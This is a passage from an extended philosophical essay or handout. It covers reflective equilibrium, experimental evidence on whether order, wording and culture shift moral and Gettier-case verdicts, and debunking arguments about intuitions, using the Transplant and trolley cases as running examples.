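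Scanlon denies that accepting the method commits him to calling the other person's principles justified. He would first ask why they diverged. In our example, the two started with the same opinions, but one gave up a principle and the other a verdict. Each should ask whether the other's choice was reasonable, and perhaps reconsider her own. The handout raises the possibility that they do all this and still disagree. Scanlon allows that two equilibria may be equally good, and thinks this judgment is no less objective than the judgment that one is better.

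People with different evidence can have justified beliefs that contradict each other, as when one traveller's timetable lists a train at nine and another's lists it at ten. But once the travellers compare timetables, both should become less confident. So should a reader who discovers that an equally reasonable step would have led her to the other equilibrium. In the small calculation above, the two end points have the same score, and the choice between them was random. She may keep her view as a working hypothesis, but being in equilibrium gives her no reason to prefer it.

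Folke Tersman, whose argument Brun and colleagues summarise, wants to reduce divergence at the start. If someone as competent as I am disputes a judgement, he says, it is not a considered judgement and I should not use it. This resembles Sidgwick's agreement test. Tersman acknowledges the drawback that more theories will fit the smaller set of judgements. Applied to Transplant, his rule would remove both utilitarianism and the verdict on the surgeon. The two theories agree on most of the remaining verdicts, such as that the drug should go to the five.

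### Whether the method excludes anything

Defenders of wide equilibrium tend to answer critics by incorporating their points. If Singer argues that evolution distorts our verdicts on killing, they add his theory to their background theories and revise the verdicts if it convinces them. Singer called the method "close to vacuous" for this reason. Joseph Raz said it merely takes us back to ordinary argument about which methods and theories are good, and is not a method at all.

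Scanlon grants most of this but thinks the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified in advance on some other basis, and excluding any class of considered judgements from the start. So a follower of the method can't begin with Sidgwick's axioms and refuse to let any verdict count against them, or join the radical empiricist in refusing to admit verdicts at all. These restrictions are enough to make the method controversial. In logic, for example, Ben Martin argues that we should not be prepared to revise some judgements, such as the judgement that certain inferences in mathematical proofs are acceptable.

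DePaul goes further, arguing that any alternative is irrational. A person who doesn't use the method must give up reflecting, leave some of her beliefs out of account for no reason, or reflect fully and then believe something other than what seems most likely to her. None of these sounds sensible. But the argument succeeds because DePaul's version of the method requires so little. A person need only consider everything relevant and settle conflicts in whatever way then seems most likely to be correct, and the gambler could say he had done that. The handout also notes that a person can have good grounds for dropping a belief without realising that she has them, so someone who obeyed a sound rule for excluding beliefs might do better than someone who trusted her reflections.

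Defenders of reflective equilibrium may be describing different methods when they answer different objections. They stress that everything is open to revision when critics complain of bad starting points, but stress the weight of initial commitments when critics complain that nothing is fixed. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) ask whether a single version can survive all the objections. They think one can, provided that its defenders stop tying the method to the view that coherence is what justifies beliefs.

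### Which judgement is in error

Every version of the method treats all judgements as fallible. Rawls said that even our firmest convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, are only provisional fixed points. So the verdict on the surgeon could turn out to be mistaken, and so could utilitarianism. Freivogel tried every possible set of initial commitments, 2,186 per topic, in 30 of his random topics. These usually led to only about 22 different equilibria per topic, but in every topic each sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another, so any judgement could be rejected from some starting point.

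When the reader finds that her four opinions about Transplant are inconsistent, she can infer that at least one is false. Goodman would have her give up the one she is most willing to lose, and DePaul the one that comes to seem least likely. Both rely on her own comparison of the opinions. If she is more confident of the verdict because she pictured the young man's face, reflective equilibrium allows her to keep it for that reason, unless she happens to notice this influence and it bothers her.

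The formal model does settle the choice for her, as one of Freivogel's examples shows. The example has three verdicts: a judge may not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may turn the trolley, and nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop it. It also has one principle, that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing somebody. The principle implies the verdicts on the judge and the bridge, and contradicts the one on the bystander. In the model, a person who starts with the three verdicts adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not turn the trolley, which is what Thomson concluded in 2008.

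The person rejects the verdict on the bystander because it doesn't fit the other sentences on the list. If they add the consent principle, which implies all three verdicts, they adopt it and keep all three, though nothing about the bystander has changed. Someone who gives up a verdict because no principle accommodates it should therefore keep a note of it, in case the fault lay with the principles people had thought of so far.

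## Testing whether verdicts shift with wording, order or audience

A verdict can fit all of a person's principles and still depend on something irrelevant, such as which story she read just before. Anyone who argues from Transplant therefore has to decide how far to trust the verdict if different wording, order or readers might have changed it. She can't tell by reflection alone whether they would have, because she first met the case in one form and one order. Experimental philosophers and psychologists test for these effects by randomly assigning people to different versions of a case and comparing their answers.

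### How much error a shift reveals

Suppose 100 people judge a case before reading anything else, and 80 of them call the act wrong. Another 100 judge it after reading a different case, and only 60 call it wrong. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so roughly 60 people in the first group would have called the act wrong if they had read the other case first. The order of the cases would therefore change the verdicts of at least about 20 people in every 100.

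The order doesn't change whether the act is wrong, so each person who would switch answers falsely in one of the two orders. If half of all readers get each order, order alone makes at least 10 answers in every 100 false. In general:

share of answers made false by order ≥ (difference between the two groups' shares) / 2

This is a minimum, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. If 35 people in 100 would switch from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 15 would switch the other way, the groups differ by only 20 in 100, but 50 people would switch and order makes 25 answers in 100 false. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that experiments which show each person only one version can't measure the full extent of the effect. They gave the same people both versions and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of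 moral judgement.

The floor also leaves out errors unrelated to order. If the act in the example really is wrong, 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second are mistaken, which is 30 per cent of the 200. If it isn't wrong, 70 per cent are mistaken. So at least 30 per cent of the answers are false, though order need account for only 10 percentage points of that. If all 200 people had agreed, the floor would be zero, but all of them could still be wrong.

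Chance can also affect the size of a difference between groups. With 100 people in each group, a measured difference of 20 points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true difference could be as small as 8.

### Whether people from different cultures judge Gettier cases differently

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave short stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University and compared their answers by ancestry. In one story, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. Thieves recently stole the Buick, and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, another American make. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

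Of 66 students of European descent, 49 chose "only believes", the standard answer among philosophers. Only 10 of 23 students of East Asian descent and 9 of 23 students whose families came from the Indian subcontinent chose it.

The researchers also used a version of Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, in which a falling rock changes a man's brain so that his beliefs about the temperature are always right, though he has no idea why. Philosophers use the case against reliabilism, the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. About 68 per cent of the students of European descent and 88 per cent of those of East Asian descent denied that the man knows the temperature. The gap disappeared in two other versions, one in which scientists rewire his brain on behalf of his community's elders and one in which everyone on his island has the same ability.

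Weinberg and colleagues concluded that methods that start from intuitions, such as reflective equilibrium, would give different groups different standards for what to believe. They found this result preposterous and took it as a reason to reject the methods. But their argument depends on the differences being real, and one of the groups had only 23 students. The gap between students of European and East Asian descent on the Buick story was 31 percentage points, and the margin of error runs from about 8 to 54.

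Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the experiments with four samples, two online and two in person, and did not find the reported differences. The entry *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failed replication, from 2015, in which Kim and Yuan found no cultural difference on the Buick story.

Machery and colleagues (2017) then tested Gettier cases at 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages, and found that people broadly shared the philosophers' verdict. Stich, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, was one of the researchers. Psychologists later gave three pairs of stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to credit someone with knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief as in a Gettier case, though the size of the effect varied by story. So the verdict on Smith is a widespread tendency, but many people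 everywhere don't share it.

Philosophers still dispute how far this stability extends. Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, cited 30 studies in which a surprising pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Machery and Stich replied that he had chosen his studies selectively. *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, presents their survey of 90 studies with more than 75,000 participants that report differences between groups. Knobe answered, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, that even these studies show the same basic patterns in each group. His 2021 review, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, argues that intuitions are also stable across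 the circumstances in which people judge.

Critics and defenders of intuitions can both be right about the data. With 5,000 people in each of two groups, a gap between 60 and 62 per cent is statistically significant, but it would account for about one mistaken answer in 100, and a philosopher who relied on the majority verdict would get the same result from either group. Critics need gaps large enough to matter, and the Buick story no longer provides one, although it once seemed to provide the clearest.

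Experimental philosophy's record on replication is otherwise fairly good. *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70 per cent of the results held up. Because the sample covered the whole field, this figure is weak evidence about whether a particular effect of culture or order is real.

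### Whether order changes verdicts

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that verdicts on Truetemp depend on what people read first. Compared with readers who began with Truetemp, those who had just judged a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that the man knows the temperature, and those who had just judged a clear case of ignorance were more willing. Philosophers cited the result for years as evidence that intuitions are unstable.

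*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports three attempts to replicate the order effect on Truetemp verdicts, one in Polish and two in English, and none found it. Three later experiments with large samples also failed to confirm the original predictions. It now seems unreasonable to discount a verdict on Truetemp because of where the case appeared in a list.

The evidence is much stronger for moral cases. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of stories in different orders to 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Some stories contrasted turning a trolley with pushing a man into its path. Others contrasted harmful acts with harmful omissions, or careless people who caused a death with equally careless people who by luck did not. The order changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts.

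The order of the cases also changed which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, causing harm as a side effect may be permissible even when using the same harm as a means would not be. It is close to the consent principle that a critic of utilitarianism might adopt to explain Transplant. If the order of the cases influences which principle she accepts, its fit with her verdicts on those cases is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

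In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to reduce these effects by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The delay did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, said they had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected. By Schwitzgebel's estimate, order moved opinion by about 10 to 20 points on whether the two members of a pair were morally equivalent. By the formula above, at least 5 to 10 per cent of those answers were false.

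People judge the bystander case more harshly if they have judged the footbridge case first, but judging the bystander case first makes much less difference to their verdict on the footbridge case. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* describes two explanations. The first is that people treat their first verdict as evidence about the second case and update their beliefs more in one direction than in the other. The second is that the first story makes one causal feature stand out, and readers carry it over to the next story.

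If the first explanation is right, a change of verdict might be reasonable, because someone who condemns pushing the man may then see for the first time that turning the trolley also kills somebody. The arithmetic still holds, since the verdicts in the two orders contradict each other. But her later verdict may be the better one. If so, she should discount the answer she would have given without the footbridge case.

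Reversing the order of two cases can't show which case affected judgements of the other. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, which found lopsided effects in legal judgements, recommends more elaborate designs. Two cases give four conditions: each judged alone and each judged after the other. Without the cases judged alone, a researcher can't tell whether the footbridge case raised objections to turning the trolley or the trolley case lowered objections to pushing.

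### Whether wording changes verdicts

In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some were told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others were told that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The options are the same, but 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain one, compared with 22 per cent of the second. If one choice is better than the other, the wording alone made at least a quarter of the answers wrong.

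Most effects of this kind are smaller. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on moral judgements about options described by either their good or their bad outcomes. The wording moved answers by 0.50 standard deviations on average, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If people's leanings follow a bell curve centred on the dividing line between two answers, a shift of 0.50 moves about 20 per cent of people across the line, and a shift of 0.22 moves about 9 per cent. The minimum error rate is half the share who switch, so about 10 per cent or 4 per cent.

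Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed the experiments and estimated that a change of framing, including order, leaves about four in five moral judgements unchanged. She thought critics were wrong to infer from framing effects that moral intuitions are unreliable. If one judgement in five changes, framing makes one in ten false, which is compatible with moral intuitions being right most of the time. But her estimate has the same limits as the experiments, and judgements that stay the same under every framing could still be mistaken, so it is a poor basis for claiming that moral intuitions are reliable.

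*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. A person's two answers differed in 62 per cent of pairs, counting differences of a single point, but the average gap was only about one point per pair.

The participants then judged the cases again. Those who saw them one at a time removed the discrepancy completely in 38 per cent of the inconsistent pairs. Those who saw both cases on one screen did so in 52 per cent. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent did not clearly help further. Overall, the verdicts stayed as far apart as before in 30 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and moved further apart in 7 per cent.

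Findings that holding a hot drink or sitting at a dirty desk could change a person's moral judgements have failed to replicate, but framing effects have replicated well, as Knobe (2025) notes in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. He thinks framing effects come from intuitions that are each stable but contradict one another. He still feels drawn to the sure option in one wording of the disease case and to the gamble in the other, while also feeling that the wording can't matter.

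Newer experiments by Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen fit this picture. They used self-reports and mouse movements to look for conflict in people's answers to fifteen thought experiments, as described in Bauer (2026), in *XPHI UK Work in Progress Workshop Series*. The more popular an answer was, the more its opponents tended to feel drawn to it. A utilitarian who says that the surgeon may operate is therefore likely to feel drawn to the popular answer. For her, a framing effect reflects two stable, conflicting inclinations more than unreliable judgment, and she still has to decide which inclination to trust.

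### Whether people fill in the case differently

Defenders of case verdicts often reply that people who read different versions may be judging different situations. In the disease case, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader may suppose that some of them will recover. If so, the two groups don't disagree, and the arithmetic doesn't apply.

Differences in the details readers imagine may well explain part of some wording effects. They explain order effects less easily, because every reader gets the same words, though an earlier story could still suggest details. This explanation defends the accuracy of verdicts but makes them less useful. Before reporting that nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, a critic of utilitarianism should ask respondents whether they took the stipulations, such as secrecy, to be true.

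### Whether surveys measure intuitions

Another reply is that a quick answer on a form is not the kind of judgement philosophers rely on. One version is that respondents may say "know" when they mean only "feel sure", as people at a racecourse do when they say they "just knew" a horse would win. Weinberg and colleagues checked for this with a story about a man who sometimes gets a special feeling that a coin will land heads, and is right about half the time. Almost nobody in any group said he knew.

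*Justified True Belief Revisited* (Bauer 2026) reports that Helen Fischer asked 1,295 Americans whether people "know" various claims about climate change and astrophysics. More than half said people knew false claims that they firmly believed, while only about a quarter said people knew true, well-supported claims that they believed weakly. If ordinary speakers use "knows" mainly for conviction, a survey about Smith may be weak evidence about the notion of knowledge that interested Gettier. Moral surveys seem less exposed to this problem, since it's hard to think of an everyday use of "wrong" that leaves out right and wrong.

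How a question is worded can matter more than who answers it. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages, on whether people demand more for knowledge when a mistake would have serious consequences. The stakes made no difference when participants were asked whether a person with a fixed body of evidence knew something, but they did when participants were asked how much evidence she would need to collect before she knew. Both results held across cultures. So a theory of knowledge based on one form of question could conflict with verdicts obtained by the other, even if everyone agreed on their answers to each.

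Weinberg and colleagues also answered the objection that only intuitions in which something seems necessarily true count, as in BonJour's apparent insights. They replied that if the verdict on a simple Gettier case doesn't have this feature, too few verdicts have it to support a theory of knowledge. If it does, such insights are far from universal, since about a quarter of the students of European descent thought that the person in the case has knowledge.

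A related defence is that people would answer more like philosophers if they thought harder. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues ran five studies with more than 1,800 participants and found that encouraging careful reflection changed their answers little. This is compatible with the result on paired cases, because thinking longer about one story doesn't show a person that she would judge an equivalent one differently.

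Low-quality respondents can also distort survey results. *Reflection-philosophy order effects and correlations across samples*, a preregistered study of ten thought experiments, recruited people through several online services and a university, and one source supplied up to 18 times as many low-quality respondents as another. People who answer at random pull every result towards an even split, which can make a shared verdict look disputed. There is little sign, however, that participants say what they think the researcher wants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* gave 752 people a moral dilemma, and hints about the answer the researchers expected did not detectably change the responses.

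### Whether experts do better

Proponents of the expertise defence accept the experimental results on ordinary people but deny that these apply to philosophers. They argue that we don't judge physics by the guesses of first-year students, and that philosophers have spent years learning to attend to the details of a case and ignore what is irrelevant.

Experiments have tended to count against the claim that philosophers' first reactions are less prone to bias than other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found philosophers no less susceptible than other academics to the effects of order and wording. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz 2011) found that extraversion predicts what experts on free will say about it, as it does for ordinary people. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge an act differently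 when the story says "you" instead of naming someone else. Philosophers' answers sometimes differed from other people's but were no more stable. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* presents an experiment on sentences such as "Jack sees the problems behind him", in which a reader has to set aside the literal sense of "sees". Philosophers' command of concepts did not make them less prone to bias.

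The most favourable result comes from a study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, described in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* on Daily Nous. They tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. In one story, a shark is heading for five swimmers, and a man on a pier can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read a question about the people saved, and others read one about the people killed. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople.

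A defender can reply that these experiments test philosophers without the conditions that help them judge cases well. Philosophers normally compare many variants, write down their reasons, and hear objections from colleagues, sometimes for decades, as Thomson did when she reconsidered the bystander case. This reply is plausible, and it gets some support from the finding that people judge better when they see two cases together. But it supports only verdicts reached through long discussion, not a philosopher's immediate reaction reported as data. Even a long discussion is unreliable if everyone in it read the cases in the same order, as people who learned the trolley problem from the same textbook probably did.

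### Which verdicts to discount, and by how much

The findings count most against verdicts that divide people, because an irrelevant influence can only change the verdict of someone who might have gone the other way. If 95 per cent of people condemn an act in one order and 90 per cent in the other, at most 15 per cent would switch with the order, and only if the dissenters in each order are all different people. One of a switcher's two answers must be false, so order makes between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent of all answers false. If the figures are 80 and 60 per cent, as many as 60 per cent could switch, and order makes between 10 and 30 per cent of answers false.

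So the verdict on the surgeon needs only a small discount on this account, provided that proper samples confirm Thomson's finding that everyone she asked shared it. The verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley needs a larger discount, and so does the judgement that turning the trolley and pushing the man differ morally, which changes with the order of the cases. An opponent of utilitarianism needs only the verdict on the surgeon to use Transplant as a counterexample, but she also needs the verdict on the bystander to defend the consent principle by its fit with both cases.

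The odds show how much to discount a verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person judges such cases correctly 80% of the time when order doesn't sway her, so her verdict supports its content by 4 to 1. Suppose also that order settles one in five of her answers regardless of the truth. Those answers will be right about half the time, so she is right overall in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 of cases, and her verdict supports its content by 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8 to 1. For the disease case, where wording seems to settle about half the answers, the same calculation gives 0.65 to 0.35, or less than 2 to 1.

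She can often improve on an average discount by asking which verdict the influence favoured. If she read the footbridge case first and still thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley, she judged against the influence, which favours condemning him, and can keep her 4 to 1. If she condemned him after reading the cases in that order, she should put both on one page, reword them in terms of the people who die and then of the people who live, and judge them again a few weeks later, starting with the bystander. If her verdict changes with the order, she should treat it as no evidence either way until she finds a reason to prefer one of the two verdicts.

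## Discounting a verdict because of what causes it

Few people would defend a verdict that they reached only because they had read another case first, since the order of the cases has nothing to do with right and wrong. Some philosophers also want to discount verdicts that don't change with order or wording, because they suspect that these verdicts come from evolution, emotion or a quirk in how people weigh losses. So anyone who uses Transplant has to decide whether a verdict's origin is a reason to set it aside. Philosophers call an argument that it is a debunking argument. It has this form:

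1. F caused the verdict.
2. F has no bearing on whether the verdict is true.
3. So the fact that people reach the verdict gives it no support.

The argument is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the support for the verdict without showing that the verdict is false, just as learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall weakens the reason to think the wall is red.

To establish the second premise, a debunker has to rule out indirect connections between the cause and the truth as well as obvious ones. Suppose a girl learned her multiplication tables because she was afraid of her teacher, who scolded her only for wrong answers. Her fear led her to true beliefs, even though fear seems to have nothing to do with the product of 7 and 8.

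### Harman's argument and Pust's reply

Gilbert Harman gave a general argument of this kind in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has passed. The best explanation of her thought includes the proton. If someone sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately judges that this is wrong, Harman thought we could explain her judgement by the moral principles she tacitly accepts, without assuming that the act really is wrong. He said the same about the judgement that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient to save five others, which is the verdict on Transplant. He granted that a moral principle could explain why the act is wrong, but denied that it could explain why anyone judged it to be wrong.

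Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Apart from facts about which judgements she makes, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of her making those judgements.
2. Moral claims do not belong to that explanation.
3. So she is not justified in believing any moral claim.

Nicholas Sturgeon rejected the second premise. He asked whether the observer would still have condemned the children if they had not been doing anything wrong. If they had been stroking the cat, she would not have, so the wrongness of what they did seems to help explain her judgement. Pust objects that this changes the act. Her judgement was about setting fire to a cat, so the right question is whether she would still condemn that act if it were not wrong. That supposition is impossible, because two acts can't differ morally unless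 they differ in some other way. The problem is clearest in Transplant, where the description fixes what the surgeon does. On one standard account, a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is trivially true, so Sturgeon's test would make every necessary truth relevant to every judgement.

Pust instead attacks the first premise. Many people don't find it obvious, and it conflicts with many beliefs that seem as well justified as any, including beliefs about what is possible. Anyone who defended it by appealing to what seems true about justification would be using the kind of evidence it rules out. Pust's main objection, which he also raised against Goldman, is that the premise fails its own test, because its truth does not help explain why anybody accepts it.

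This stops anyone from using the premise to justify a conclusion about morality, though it doesn't show that the premise is false. A sceptic might adopt the premise only for the sake of argument, to show that intuitions discredit themselves. Pust answers that the premise would have to seem true to people who rely on intuitions, and that they have stronger intuitions against it.

Pust's reply allows narrower arguments, as long as their premises don't equally discredit beliefs about justification. A debunker therefore has to name a particular cause and give a reason to think it misleads people.

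### How to find the cause

People can't always find the cause of a judgment by asking themselves why they made it. *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (Voorhoeve 2009) is an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman discusses the method of the philosopher Frances Kamm, who imagines a case vividly and then looks for what causes her verdict. Kahneman thinks that the reason she finds may not be the cause. In one experiment, people decided how much compensation to give a man who had been shot in the arm during a robbery. Some read that he was in his usual shop, and others that he had gone to a different shop because his usual one was closed. The median awards differed by $100,000, although further research showed that people did not consider the choice of shop a good reason for a larger award.

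Voorhoeve replies that philosophers like Kamm also check whether the suspected factor determines their verdicts in other cases. But Kahneman points out that seeing the cases side by side can change the verdicts. People who read both versions of the robbery would probably have thought the choice of shop irrelevant, so comparing the versions would have hidden its influence on people who read only one.

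Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, used brain scans to study why most people would turn a trolley onto one man to save five but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of turning a switch.

In each of two experiments, nine students read 60 dilemmas in the scanner and pressed a button to say whether an act was "appropriate". Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers called a moral dilemma personal if the act could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did not merely redirect an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included the footbridge, throwing people off a sinking lifeboat, and a version of Transplant in which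 someone steals one person's organs for five others. The impersonal ones included turning the trolley and keeping money from a lost wallet.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of an act in a personal dilemma than to reject it, with averages of 6.8 and 5.0 seconds. The researchers inferred that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction.

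Later analysis did not support the result about response times. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, explains that the personal dilemmas included some that were hardly dilemmas, such as whether to push a hated boss off a building. Almost everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for rejections. When Greene's team left out such cases, they found no reliable difference, and other researchers' reanalysis of the data contradicted the prediction. A larger study also linked activity in one brain area associated with emotion to approval of harmful acts in personal dilemmas, so emotion was not linked only to rejecting them. The scans also compared groups of dilemmas, so they provide little evidence about what produced the verdict on the organ case in particular.

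### Whether the cause is morally irrelevant

Greene and colleagues claimed to describe how people judge, not to show which judgements are right. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, draws a moral conclusion from their work. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could kill only at close range, by hitting, strangling, or using a stick or stone. Singer thinks they developed immediate emotional reactions to this kind of violence. Switches on railway tracks are far too recent for people to have developed a similar reaction to them. So people recoil from pushing the man but not from diverting the trolley. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that one should push the man too.

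A critic can answer that Singer also relies on an intuition, namely that five deaths are worse than one. Singer suggests that this intuition has a different source. He doubts that evolution produced it, because evolution gave people little concern for strangers as such. He compares it with Sidgwick's axioms and calls it a rational intuition.

Berker thinks that the evolutionary argument proves too much, since utilitarian judgements and our ability to do mathematics presumably have an evolutionary history too. Tracing the verdict against pushing to emotion helps only if we have a reason to think that emotion misleads people about morality. Nor can we call the emotion an unreliable mental shortcut unless we already know which moral answers are correct.

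According to Berker, the best version of Singer's argument is that people are responding to how close and physical the violence is, and that this is morally irrelevant. The claim that it is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and no brain scan supports it. The argument would be just as good without the word "emotional".

Berker also doubts that people are responding to closeness. In one of Kamm's cases, the five sit on a giant revolving tray in the trolley's path. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will crush a bystander. This meets the researchers' criteria for a personal dilemma, yet Kamm thinks pushing the tray is permissible. Perhaps people object to pushing the man in the footbridge case because the rescuer uses his body to stop the trolley. If so, opponents of utilitarianism will deny that the factor is irrelevant, since many of them think that using him this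 way is what makes pushing him wrong. They can also say that utilitarian verdicts come from ignoring something relevant, namely that the people who gain are not the people who lose.

Berker is right that the scans can't settle this dispute, although he allows that they may suggest where to look for the factor. But a debunking argument can legitimately rely on an intuition, as the argument against verdicts that change with order does. The intuition needs to be less open to dispute than the verdict it is meant to undermine, and sometimes it is. Berker himself says that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. If experiments showed that people condemned pushing the man only because of this difference, their verdict would lose its support.

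In a 2009 study of cases where an agent harms one person to save five, Greene's team concluded that people object most when the agent does so intentionally and with the force of his own muscles. But Berker points out that participants who were unsure the five would be saved were also more likely to object. Some of them may have been judging a different case, so the study does not establish that the agent's use of muscular force caused their objections.

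### Losses and gains

Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, tried to use Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory to explain the verdict that doing harm is worse than allowing it. According to the theory, people compare outcomes with a reference point, and a loss from that point affects them more than an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky used it to explain why people choose differently when told that 200 of 600 people will be saved than when told that 400 will die.

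Warren Quinn described a rescuer who can save either five people from drowning or one person elsewhere. She may save the five. In a second case, she can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road, and most people think she may not. Quinn took this to support a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. On Horowitz's explanation, the man on the road starts out safe, so people see his death as a loss. The one person elsewhere is already in danger, so they see leaving him there as only a failure to gain. People would then judge the two cases differently because of how they react to losses and gains, even if doing and allowing harm were morally equivalent.

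Colombo (2018) describes Kamm's answer in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*. Kamm argues first that the distinction between doing and allowing does not coincide with the distinction between gains and losses. If I block an ambulance on its way to a dying man, I only deprive him of a gain, but I have done something to bring about his death. If I watch a healthy man walk into a river and drown, he suffers a loss, but I have merely allowed it. Blocking the ambulance does not seem acceptable just because the patient was already dying, which is some evidence that people respond to more than losses. Kamm also claims that rewording a case changes whether people see a gain or a loss, but does not similarly change whether something counts as doing or allowing.

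Colombo accepts the first claim but doubts the second, and suggests that in the disease case the distinction between doing and allowing may explain people's attitudes to risk, rather than the reverse. People who read that 400 will die under a programme may see choosing it as causing deaths, while people who read that it will save 200 may see themselves as doing good and allowing other deaths. This explanation would fit the same experimental results, so those results alone can't show that loss aversion explains the moral distinction. Dreisbach, in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, also argues that prospect theory has not been shown to explain verdicts on trolley cases better than its rivals.

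Van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, raises a different objection, that Horowitz misunderstands the role of people's higher-order reflection on their first reactions. This seems a good reply if the distinction still appears important after people have learned about loss aversion, but it is less persuasive if the same bias also affects their reflection.

### When an explanation is good enough

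These disputes suggest that an explanation of a verdict justifies setting it aside when it meets three conditions:

- It shows why people would reach the verdict even if it were false.
- It does not equally remove the verdicts on the other side.
- It has better support than the verdict itself.

The first condition runs into the problem that Pust raised for Sturgeon, because we can't keep a case fixed and imagine its moral status being different. But we can ask whether the same cause produces mistakes in cases where we know the answer on other grounds. For example, disgust at cutting up corpses once led many people to condemn dissection for medical teaching, which few now think wrong. This record is a reason to distrust a verdict that comes from the same disgust.

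Harman's argument fails the second condition because it removes every moral verdict, along with his own premise about justification. An argument that discredits whatever evolution produced has a similar problem. The condition doesn't protect a verdict just because the other side has bad verdicts too. If one cause discredits both, neither verdict counts, and the two sides have to settle the dispute on other grounds.

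The remaining condition is that the whole explanation, including the claim that the cause is irrelevant, must have support that doesn't depend on the theory it is used to establish. If the only reason to call the cause irrelevant is that utilitarianism implies it, the explanation can't help to establish utilitarianism. *Explaining Away Intuitions* illustrates a related point with Ernest Sosa's work on knowledge. Some philosophers think that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it had been false. Sosa thinks they confuse this with the requirement that she would not easily have believed it without its being true. His diagnosis might explain why the first requirement is attractive, but it doesn't show that the second is correct, which he argues for separately.

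An explanation that falls short of the last condition can still reduce a verdict's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person would reach a certain verdict 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Her reaching it then supports its truth by 4 to 1. A debunking explanation, if correct, means that she would reach the verdict whether or not it was true. If she gives the explanation a 50 per cent chance of being correct, the support falls to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 1.5 to 1. If she gives it a 10 per cent chance, the support is still about 2.9 to 1.

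### The verdict on the surgeon

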